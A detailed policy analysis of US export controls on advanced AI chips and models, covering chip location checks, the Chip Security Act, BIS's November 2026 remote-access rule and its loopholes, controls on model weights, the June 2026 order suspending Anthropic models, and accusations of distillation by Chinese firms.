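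Measuring electricity use is a cheap way to check a chip inventory. A thousand busy eight-chip H100 servers need more than ten megawatts, not counting cooling. If a company claims to run that many but its data centre uses only two megawatts, the gap needs explaining, though many of the servers may be idle. In a shared building, power records can't distinguish one customer's chips from another's.

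The three checks work best in combination. An inventory lists the chips that should be at a site, timed signals confirm that most of them are there, and inspectors visit the places where chips have failed to respond. If an agency has few officers abroad, this would be a much better use of their time than visiting data centres at random.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is one of the three chip measures that congressional leaders want in the defence bill. It would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, as Eastland reports. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows this to be done through inspections of facilities, attestations by companies, or signals from the chips themselves. Under the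 strictest option, a chip would have to signal its location when it came online.

A rule that a company could satisfy with a signed statement would add little to the paperwork exporters already collect, because a customer willing to lie about where its chips are going would probably sign a false statement too. The rule would at least give prosecutors another false statement to pursue.

As introduced in May 2025, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification, and gave Commerce and the Defense Department a year from enactment to study further safeguards. The final text may set different deadlines. The requirement would not affect chips smuggled before it took effect.

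In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia representatives had said in technical discussions that they could implement the measures. He summarised their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not answer the magazine's request for confirmation.

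The two statements may be about different things. Timing a reply from a chip that is online and whose owner cooperates is not difficult, and the physics is well understood. It is much harder to build a system that works for every exported chip, withstands tampering and rarely flags an honest owner wrongly. Such a system can fairly be called untested at that scale, but calling the bill as drafted infeasible is harder to defend, since inspections and attestations would satisfy it.

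Tracking could also hurt sales, because foreign customers may distrust hardware that reports its location to an American firm. Chinese authorities have accused Nvidia of building backdoors into its chips, which the company denies. Foster plans a bill that would go further than tracking by requiring a licence to operate an advanced chip. A system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. The chip could stop working if it reached the wrong user, so customers abroad would have to trust the United States not to misuse that power.

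### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has begun to require some checks without waiting for the law. In early November 2026 it reportedly began requiring new cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use its Fleet Intelligence software if they wanted to become official partners, which get preferred access to chips. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require the software for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The software lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia also said it would continue its own checks at customers' sites after delivery.

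An operator installs a small program on each server, which sends data on temperature, power use and faults to an online service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia explains in a technical description that the program can't change the server's settings and that anyone can inspect its code. On the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the program also collects evidence signed with a certificate stored on the chip, which confirms that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its basic software. This check doesn't work on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200.

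It is less clear how the software establishes location. The technical description says it groups servers by the site where the operator enrolled them. The description does not mention timing signals. An earlier report, Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location*, describes an optional check that compares a chip's response time with an expected value. Nvidia hasn't said which method it will use in BIS audits or when the requirement begins, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). If an audit relied only on the operator's own enrolment, the software would be closer to an inventory with verified serial numbers than a location check.

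When the software was optional, Jacobs judged in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to stop smuggling, because operators could decline to use it. The new requirement partly answers that objection. But Nvidia can't use the software to disable a chip, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has disclosed no penalties for operators that don't comply. Its most obvious sanction is to refuse to sell them more chips, which matters to an operator that plans to keep growing but not to one that has already diverted all the chips it wanted.

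The requirement also leaves out many buyers. The announcement applies to foreign neoclouds and doesn't mention foreign companies that buy chips for their own use, or American companies with data centres abroad. Those American companies are also exempt from the new licence requirement in the five countries. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 data-centre chips, fewer than CNAS's median estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024.

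Even complete tracking of chips would not reveal that a Chinese company was renting one in Malaysia. The chip would respond to location checks from the right place, and an inspector would find it in its rack.

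## Renting computing power across borders

A customer who rents computing power does not take delivery of any chips. For example, a company in Hangzhou can send its data and programs to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, train a model there on a thousand Nvidia chips and download the result.

BIS accepted such arrangements for years. The EAR apply to goods, software and technical information, and BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that a company selling computing capacity over a network exports none of these to its customer. It confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In a passage quoted by WilmerHale, BIS reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The opinion mattered much more after October 2022,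 because Chinese companies then needed a licence to buy advanced chips but could still rent them.

### How much Chinese companies rent

In an early case, the United States had barred iFlytek, a Chinese AI company, from buying Nvidia's A100 chips. iFlytek could still rent them through third parties, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS concluded that Chinese companies could train models effectively on chips they rented for long periods. The chips in such a case may be inside China, so the case shows that renting can replace buying, but it doesn't show how much renting happens across borders.

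Import figures suggest that a lot of it does. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips after the controls tightened, National Law Review reports, even though several other importers have much larger economies. But some of those chips were probably smuggled onwards, and many serve Western companies.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports both figures. If they are right, renting would supply more than four times as much of that computing power as smuggling.

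The forecast is hard to check because host governments know little about who rents what. Malaysia's trade ministry did not yet have details from data centre operators about their customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the newspaper that operators had never had to disclose this information and that most had signed confidentiality agreements with their customers.

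### Earlier attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 BIS proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, roughly as banks do, and make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to tell BIS when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with malicious hacking. BIS had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the reporting duty. The proposal would have identified most renters without stopping them, and it did not cover a Malaysian operator that rented out its own machines.

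The AI Diffusion Rule took limited steps towards restricting cloud access, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026), but BIS never enforced it. When BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, it issued guidance on renting, which said that an exporter might need a licence if it knew that a foreign cloud company would use the chips to train models for customers from restricted countries, and that the models were for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The guidance did not clearly cover renting chips to train an ordinary chatbot.

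A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled items through internet or cloud services. The House passed one version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised version on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Republican senators David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Chris Coons back the Senate version, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

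Industry groups and foreign governments oppose the bill because it would give the United States sweeping power over a service that crosses borders, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, supports the bill but says in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The bill had not become law when BIS released its own rule in November, and like other pending bills it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. It isn't one of the three chip bills that congressional leaders want in the defence bill, although one of those, the AI Overwatch Act, has its own provisions on overseas data centres.

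### What section 744.24 covers

The remote access rule added section 744.24 to the EAR. Under this section, a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for companies from restricted countries.

The control covers the chips in 3A090, except high-bandwidth memory, and the computers in 4A090, along with related software and technology. It also covers equipment that contains such chips but is listed elsewhere in the EAR, for example because of its encryption functions. The EAR normally disregard a small proportion of American parts in a foreign product, but a seller that knows of the restricted use can't rely on this allowance.

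The threshold applies to the computing power that the restricted companies can use, not to the data centre's total. An operator with 50,000 chips could therefore rent 700 H100s to a Chinese company without exceeding it. The threshold also appears to limit capacity rather than hours of use. If so, a company could use 757 H100s all year but would exceed the limit by using 800 for a single afternoon.

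The lawyers' summaries leave it unclear whether each customer has its own limit. WilmerHale says BIS counts the access that covered "companies" receive, which suggests that BIS adds all the companies' access together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the threshold in terms of a single company and advises operators to track computing power for each customer group. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rented 400 H100s from the same data centre, the operator would need a licence if BIS adds their access together, but not if each company has a separate limit.

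Separate sites count as one if they are "linked data centers", meaning that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough to link them, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between two buildings and running them as a single service.

Customers face the same test as chip buyers, based on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The test covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Tokyo because of its parent, and a Japanese company's subsidiary headquartered in Shanghai because of its own location. Katten lists 24 arms-embargoed countries in addition to Macau. They include China, Russia, Iraq, Cambodia and Venezuela, so the rule also restricts companies with no connection to China.

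The words "to or for" extend the control to indirect access. Holland & Knight report that, according to BIS, the words cover a data centre whose customer comes from an unrestricted country but trains models for a restricted company or provides models to one. For example, if a Japanese start-up rents 1,000 H100s from a data centre to train a model for a Chinese carmaker, the data centre is providing computing power for the carmaker.

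The control still applies after the chips arrive. If an operator later starts providing restricted companies with more computing power than permitted, BIS treats this as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in the original import. A supplier that ships chips without a licence must tell the recipient about this requirement, according to National Law Review (2026).

Operators that were already providing a "significant" volume of computing power to restricted companies when BIS published the rule have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that BIS did not define "significant" for this purpose, although it is reasonable to read it as more than 12 million TPP. An operator that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions", which probably means it will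 have trouble buying more American chips.

BIS reviews applications case by case, without presuming approval or denial. None of the usual licence exceptions apply. BIS can also write to a company and require a licence for particular goods or customers, which would let it act against a suspicious arrangement that the control does not otherwise cover.

#### The exemption for recommender systems

Chinese companies may rent any amount of computing power for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products, videos or posts that a user sees. BIS considers these systems less dangerous to national security than the most capable AI models. The exemption covers computing power used only for ranking, filtering or suggesting content, and the supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing power it receives and what checks were made. A shopping site could rent 5,000 H100s to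 rank its products, but would lose the exemption if it also used them to write product descriptions.

Operators would find it difficult to check what the machines are doing, because ranking and text generation can run on the same chips. They would need to examine the customer's software or trust the customer's description of it. BIS has also contradicted itself about the exemption. Katten notes that, according to the rule's explanatory preamble, operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence. It advises operators to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

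### A worked example

Suppose a Malaysian operator has 2,000 H100s at one site and 1,000 at another, all installed lawfully before the rule took effect. In December 2026 it rents out 600 of the chips at the larger site to a software company in Singapore that has a Chinese parent. At 15,832 TPP each, the 600 chips give the customer about 9.5 million aggregate TPP. The operator needs no licence under section 744.24, because that total is below the threshold and no other restricted company rents from it.

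The customer then asks for 200 more chips at the smaller site. The operator connects the two sites so they can share the work, which makes them linked data centres. The customer would now have access to about 12.7 million TPP, so the operator must get a licence before providing the extra chips. The operator could have added up to 157 H100s without a licence.

| Arrangement | What someone must find out | Licence under section 744.24? |
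|---|---|---|
| 600 H100s at one site | The operator: who ultimately owns the customer | No |
| 200 more at a site that is not linked | The operator: whether the two sites share work or data | No |
| 200 more at a linked site, using chips already installed | The operator: the customer's total across both sites | Yes, for the operator |
| 200 more at a linked site, using newly bought chips | The supplier: what the operator's customer checks revealed | Yes, for the supplier |
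| 800 at linked sites since before 19 November 2026 | The operator: whether the service counts as "significant" | Yes, by 17 February 2027, if it continues |

In the fourth case, the supplier would also need the licence now required for shipments to Malaysia. An American company operating the same data centre would be exempt from that licence requirement, but section 744.24 would still apply because it has no exception for American operators.

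Exceeding the threshold would also affect the operator's other customers, because the control depends on whether the data centre serves restricted companies, not on who will use a particular chip. If the operator later ordered 100 chips for a Malaysian hospital, its supplier would apparently need a licence under section 744.24 for those too.

### Knowing the customer's customers

A chip supplier usually checks its own buyer. Under the new rule, it must also obtain the checks the data centre makes on its own customers and be able to give them to BIS. Morrison Foerster therefore advises data centre operators to review their own checks promptly.

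These checks must cover direct or indirect ownership and control by anyone in a restricted country, not just the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters. For example, a cloud customer headquartered in Singapore with no majority owner may have no parent in China, but a Chinese investor who can appoint most of its board still controls it. Holland & Knight interprets the rule as counting control as well as ownership. According to National Law Review, BIS wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spin-offs.

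If a data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping. A data centre that promised its customers confidentiality would have to renegotiate those agreements or risk losing access to new chips.

In a colocation data centre, the operator provides the building, power and cooling, while tenants install their own servers. Tan notes that such operators may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power. A tenant might rent its servers to a reseller, which might then rent them to a Chinese start-up. To identify the start-up, the operator would need information from each company in between.

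Katten recommends that operators ask customers what they will use the chips for, forbid restricted uses and resale in their contracts, and keep the right to inspect and end the service. Lenders should make similar checks before financing a data centre. These steps help honest companies comply, but they are weaker against a customer that hides its Chinese client, because an operator can see how many chips an account uses but usually not who will receive the trained model.

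### Whether some rentals were already unlawful

BIS claims that an older rule already restricted some rentals. Since October 2023, section 744.23 has required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" from a restricted country. According to Holland & Knight, BIS says in the preamble to the November rule that this includes chips for a data centre where such a company remotely uses more than half of the computing power.

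This older control has no minimum size. If the larger Malaysian site in the example had contained only 1,000 H100s, the 600 rented by the Chinese-owned customer would have been 60% of the site's computing power. Anyone who shipped the chips there knowing of that arrangement would have needed a licence under section 744.23, even though the rental was well below 12 million TPP.

The phrase "for an entity" can support BIS's interpretation. A company that builds a data centre for a single Chinese tenant could reasonably be said to have bought the chips for that tenant. This interpretation is also compatible with the 2009 opinion, since BIS could treat the rental as an unregulated service and the shipment that made it possible as a regulated export.

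But BIS had not told exporters that the threshold was renting 50% of a data centre. National Law Review calls the interpretation retroactive and points out that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing power provided as a service. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier data centres "contestable". Wiley states that, before November 2026, US export controls did not bar foreign data centres from renting computing power to customers in restricted countries.

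The objection is stronger against punishing past conduct than against applying BIS's interpretation from now on. Exporters could reasonably rely on an official opinion, and BIS took no enforcement action that clearly contradicted it. A company that shipped chips to a data centre in 2024, knowing that a Chinese tenant would use 70% of them, could argue that it had no fair notice of the requirement.

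BIS now says that companies in breach of section 744.23 "should submit a voluntary self disclosure". A company that reports itself may receive a lower penalty, but it also gives the government evidence about conduct that a court might have found lawful. Katten recommends speaking to a lawyer first.

### Whether the statute covers services

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority over exports, re-exports and transfers of items. WilmerHale doubts that the Act authorises every part of the new rule, because BIS now appears to regulate a service that foreign companies provide to other foreign companies.

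BIS's authority is clearest for new shipments. If a supplier sends chips from California to Malaysia knowing that a Chinese company will rent them, an item leaves the United States, and BIS has long restricted exports based on how the recipient will use the item. The case is weaker for chips installed years ago, because the chips stay in the same rack and only the person using them over the internet changes. BIS relies on the principle that changing from a permitted use to a prohibited one counts as a transfer within the country where the chips are located.

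The deadline for existing services also raises a problem because, as WilmerHale points out, BIS did not specify which prohibition in the EAR a licence for those services would lift. If continuing the service is not itself a breach, the operator does not legally need a licence, and BIS can only threaten to restrict its future purchases.

BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. A company challenging the rule could cite this as useful evidence that BIS lacked the authority, but it would not be decisive, since an agency may ask Congress to remove doubt about a power it already has. The 2018 law excludes most of the usual ways to challenge an agency's rules in court, so judges might not consider whether BIS has the authority until it tries to penalise someone.

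Many operators care more about being able to keep buying chips than about whether BIS would win in court, so they have a strong reason to comply even if their lawyers think the rule is invalid.

### What the rule leaves out

Section 744.24 does not cover data centres inside the United States. A chip that stays in the country has not been exported, and the EAR define an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country. According to National Law Review, the rule's text therefore does not restrict what such a data centre rents out. Under this section, a Chinese company could rent 5,000 H100s in the United States without a licence, but could not rent 800 in Malaysia without one.

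This gap is less of a problem for overseeing Chinese companies' use of computing power than for denying them access to it. The US government can much more easily demand records from a data centre in the United States, or order it to disconnect a customer, than it can with one in Malaysia. But a model trained in Virginia is as useful to a Chinese company as one trained in Malaysia. The 2024 proposal on customer identification was aimed at American providers and would have let the government see such rentals.

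A customer can also divide its rentals among operators. Ten unconnected operators could each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese company, giving it 7,000 chips without any operator exceeding the threshold. Under the earlier assumptions about precision and utilisation, 7,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about six weeks if the sites trained together as efficiently as one cluster. Training that efficiently is difficult over ordinary internet connections. A customer that connected the sites itself might turn them into linked data centres, though each operator would still see only its own 700 chips.

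Dividing the work is much easier when a company only wants to run a finished model. Each copy of the model needs a small group of chips, and the copies do not have to communicate. A Chinese company could serve its users from ten foreign data centres without connecting them, so the rule limits large training runs more effectively than it limits everyday use.

Using several subsidiaries should not help if they all rent from the same operator, because the operator's ownership checks should lead to the same parent. Using a different operator for each subsidiary is more likely to work. An operator below the threshold does not have to report the rental to BIS under section 744.24, so the agency might not learn that one parent was behind all ten contracts.

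Requiring operators to report smaller rentals would make such splitting easier to detect. It would also give BIS far more records to check, and foreign companies would have to share more confidential information with the US government. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites.

### Malaysia and the cost to host countries

The Malaysian bank CIMB says Malaysia has the most to lose in Southeast Asia. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that data centres and cloud services accounted for RM123.5 billion of the RM350.4 billion in investment that the country approved in the first nine months of 2026. In CIMB's worst case, a six-month disruption to data centres and delays to a quarter of current construction would take 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027. The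 economy grew 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026, so even this would be a modest loss for the country as a whole.

The damage would fall mainly on projects that depend on Chinese customers. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that investors and lenders are reassessing the risks in Johor and elsewhere. Western cloud companies are less exposed. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, says they dominate the country's largest data centres and mainly use them for their own needs.

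Malaysian officials first promised to comply with the American rules. On 18 November, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told operators to follow them and said the ministry would inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once the US government had explained the requirements. He also asked for clarification about services to third parties, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*.

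On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). This position is hard to reconcile with the rule, because its country licence affects operators from elsewhere more than American ones. Malaysia could decline to help enforce the restrictions, but it could not make Nvidia supply an operator without a licence.

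Malaysia is also preparing to require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of American-controlled AI chips they import. The government expects to put a data-centre bill before Parliament in 2027, so operators may have to decide whether to apply for American licences before Malaysia has a complete list of these chips.

### Reactions in China and Washington

China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry accused the United States of interfering in normal business between Chinese companies and those of other countries. The commerce ministry's complaint is stronger against this rule than against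 an ordinary export ban, because the operator, the customer and the machines may all be outside the United States.

In practice, Beijing has responded cautiously. China's official account of the meeting between Trump and Xi that week did not mention AI chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, told Bloomberg that China was showing "some patience" but had many options, and that its response would depend on how the American measures affected Chinese companies. Those effects may first become clear in February, when operators must have licences to continue existing services.

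Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule, saying it closed loopholes that China had exploited for years. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* also quotes Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, who attributed the rule to the controversy over Nvidia's Jensen Huang. If political pressure did produce the rule, that might help explain the contradiction over recommender systems and the undefined volume for existing services. BIS could correct both after the comment period ends in January.

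## Model weights, software and other digital goods

A Chinese company can train a model on rented chips in Malaysia and download the weights when the run ends, without ever owning the chips. Governments designed export controls for physical goods, and files are much harder to control.

Transfers of digital files are harder to detect and reverse than shipments of physical goods. Customs officers can open a crate at the border, and inspectors can visit its destination. But a developer that sends a file keeps the original, so a stock count shows nothing missing. The copy crosses the border as encrypted internet traffic, which customs officers do not examine. The recipient can make more copies within minutes, so a government that later regrets the transfer cannot recover them all.

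Even a very large model is easy to move. At 16 bits each, the 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer them in 11 minutes. Compressed to 8 bits per weight, the model can run on a single server with eight H100s, which has about 1% of the 12 million aggregate TPP allowed under the remote access rule.

US law treats sending a file abroad as an export, because the EAR cover goods, software and technology, meaning information needed to develop, produce or use something. Showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in California also counts as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export.

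How well a control works depends on whether the supplier can still cut the user off and what else the user needs.

| Digital good | Can the supplier cut off a user later? | What else the user needs | US control in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software | Partly, by withholding keys and updates | Engineers and a chip factory | Licence for software for the newest transistors |
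| Chip design | No | An advanced chip factory | Licence for designs of controlled chips |
| Private model weights | No | Chips to run the model | No general licence based on the model's size |
| Published model weights | No | Chips to run the model | None under the EAR |
| Access to a model over the internet | Yes, at once | An internet connection | No general control |

### Chip-design software and chip designs

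Since 2022 the United States has required a licence for exports to China of design software made for gate-all-around transistors, the type used in the most advanced chips. This software is easier to control than most files because customers depend on the supplier after delivery. They need regular updates to match each factory's manufacturing process, and a digital key that expires unless the supplier renews it. In December 2024 BIS made explicit that its controls on a program also cover the keys that unlock it.

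The Commerce Department imposed a wider licence requirement in May 2025 that lasted about five weeks. A Chinese company with a valid key could presumably have kept working during that time, though without updates. A longer ban would have done more damage as keys expired, but it would also have given customers a stronger reason to use pirated copies or Chinese software.

A finished chip design does not depend on its supplier in this way, because it is a set of files describing the layers of a chip. A thief can copy those files as easily as a model's weights. Stolen weights can run on chips the thief may already own or rent, but a stolen design still requires a factory capable of making the chip. The foundry presumption therefore protects against stolen designs as well as Chinese ones, since TSMC must establish who designed a chip or how many transistors it has before exporting it.

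### The control on model weights

The only general US control on model weights was ECCN 4E091, which BIS created in the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), it covered closed-weight models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 operations. King & Spalding confirm that it did not cover open-weight models, whose weights are published, whatever their size.

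BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also applied to some models trained abroad. It adapted the foreign direct product rule by treating a data centre as a factory and the weights as its product. If the data centre used advanced chips made with American technology, the weights came under US law. A German company training a large closed model in Frankfurt on Nvidia chips would have needed to consider US export law before sending the weights to another country.

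| Model | Covered by ECCN 4E091? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | No | Below the threshold, and Meta had published the weights |
| Grok-3 at its launch, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Above the threshold, with private weights |
| Closed model at 2 × 10^26 FLOP, trained in Germany on Nvidia chips | Yes | The direct product rule for weights |
| The same German model after its developer publishes the weights | No | Open weights |

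BIS also expected cloud companies to watch for customers who might take weights out of the country. Faegre Drinker describes a new red flag for US cloud companies that train an advanced model for a foreign company's US subsidiary and then hand over the weights. The remote access rule does not cover this case because the chips stay in the United States.

A licence requirement for weights affects only the transfers that a developer chooses to make. Developers of closed models rarely sell their weights, but they do copy them to data centres abroad to serve users there. ECCN 4E091 would therefore have mainly affected where American companies could run their best models. It would have done little to prevent theft, because that depends on how well a developer secures its computers.

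Nobody had to obtain such a licence, because BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. On 19 November 2026 the remote access rule deleted ECCN 4E091 and its direct product rule, as Holland & Knight note.

An American developer can now generally sell a closed model's weights to a civilian company in Shanghai without a licence, even if the model took 10^27 FLOP to train. The EAR's rules on blacklisted buyers and on military or weapons uses still apply. The chip rules also still place some limits on models, such as the condition on transferring models trained on licensed H200s. The United States therefore controls chips far more strictly than the models trained on them, although a finished model can run on a small number of chips.

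### Published weights

Open-weight models are outside US export controls because of a long-standing principle that the EAR generally doesn't cover published software or technology. Under section 734.7, software or technology counts as published once the public can obtain it without restrictions on passing it on, for example from an open website. Anyone may then send it to any country.

Under ECCN 4E091, this principle meant that a developer of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have needed a licence to sell the weights to one company in China, but not to post them online, where every company in China could have downloaded them. Offering chips to everyone, by contrast, does not remove a licence requirement.

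The government could narrow the exclusion, as it has done before. Computer files that a machine can use directly to make a firearm remain under the EAR even after someone posts them online. A similar exception for model weights might face a constitutional challenge on free speech grounds. In 1999, a US appeals court held that export controls on encryption source code violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again. Weights are probably harder to defend as speech than source code, because people don't read them to understand an idea.

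A ban on publication would also do less to hold China back than a ban on selling it chips. Many of China's leading models are open-weight, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept theirs proprietary, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The case for controlling publication is stronger if the aim is to keep dangerous abilities from everyone. If someone discovers that a closed model helps people make weapons, its developer can repair or withdraw it, but a developer can do neither with copies that users have already downloaded. But publication also lets outside researchers examine a model directly and lets users run it without sending their data to its developer.

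### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Access to a closed model over the internet is the easiest of these goods to cut off. On 12 June 2026, for example, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with a US government directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that this was an export-control order. The order applied to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff.

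Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) draws on a copy of a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who required a licence to export the models and wrote that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might obtain them. Anthropic said the demonstration it had seen of a way around Fable 5's safeguards revealed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find.

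The restrictions lasted about two and a half weeks. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes his later announcement that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Any limits on foreign access to Mythos that remained must have had another basis, such as Anthropic's own release plans.

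Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for exports that would not otherwise require one. The Commerce Department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

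The legal basis was doubtful for two reasons, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- **Whether using a model is an export.** BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over a network, without receiving the technology or source code, is not an export. A customer who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.
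- **Whether the order could apply to all foreigners.** One of Lutnick's two legal grounds was a rule about military intelligence in specific countries, including China and Russia. He used it to require a licence for people of every foreign nationality.

Lutnick also relied on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power. A company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada asked a court to cancel the order, but the withdrawal may have left the court with nothing to decide.

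The order showed that the government can act against a model within days, faster than under any of the reporting laws. But because the government sent the order in a private letter, other developers couldn't read it to learn what would trigger a similar one. Axios reports that it was also unclear how Anthropic had resolved the government's concerns, so outsiders can't tell whether the models became safer or the government had overestimated the danger.

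Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that State, Defense and Energy officials had not reviewed the decision and did not have to. He also said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the voluntary scheme, according to S&P Global (2026). This supports the view that developers no longer saw the scheme as entirely voluntary.

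### Distillation

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities using only the model's answers. In this method, called distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model (the teacher), saves the replies, and trains another model (the student) to produce similar ones. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

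In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had used its models in this way. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for one customer.

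Training on these exchanges would take very little computing power. At 1,000 tokens per reply, they would total 16 billion tokens. Training a model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active weights on that much text would take about 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.1% of what DeepSeek used for the original run. Replies ten times as long would raise the share to only about 1%. The student still needs its own large training run first, so distillation reduces but does not eliminate a developer's need for chips. It also makes training compute a poorer guide to a model's abilities, since the student benefits from computation that someone else paid for.

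In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven laboratories in China. China called the accusations unfounded and distillation a common industry practice. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the accusations to hold back Chinese AI, Tom's Hardware reports.

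China is right that the technique is common. The American company Thinking Machines generated some early training data with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. But the technique being common doesn't rebut the more specific charge that Chinese companies used false accounts to get around a ban on their access.

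The accusers have not shown how much distillation helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure its role in China's AI industry as a whole. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute, but it also has account records that outsiders lack.

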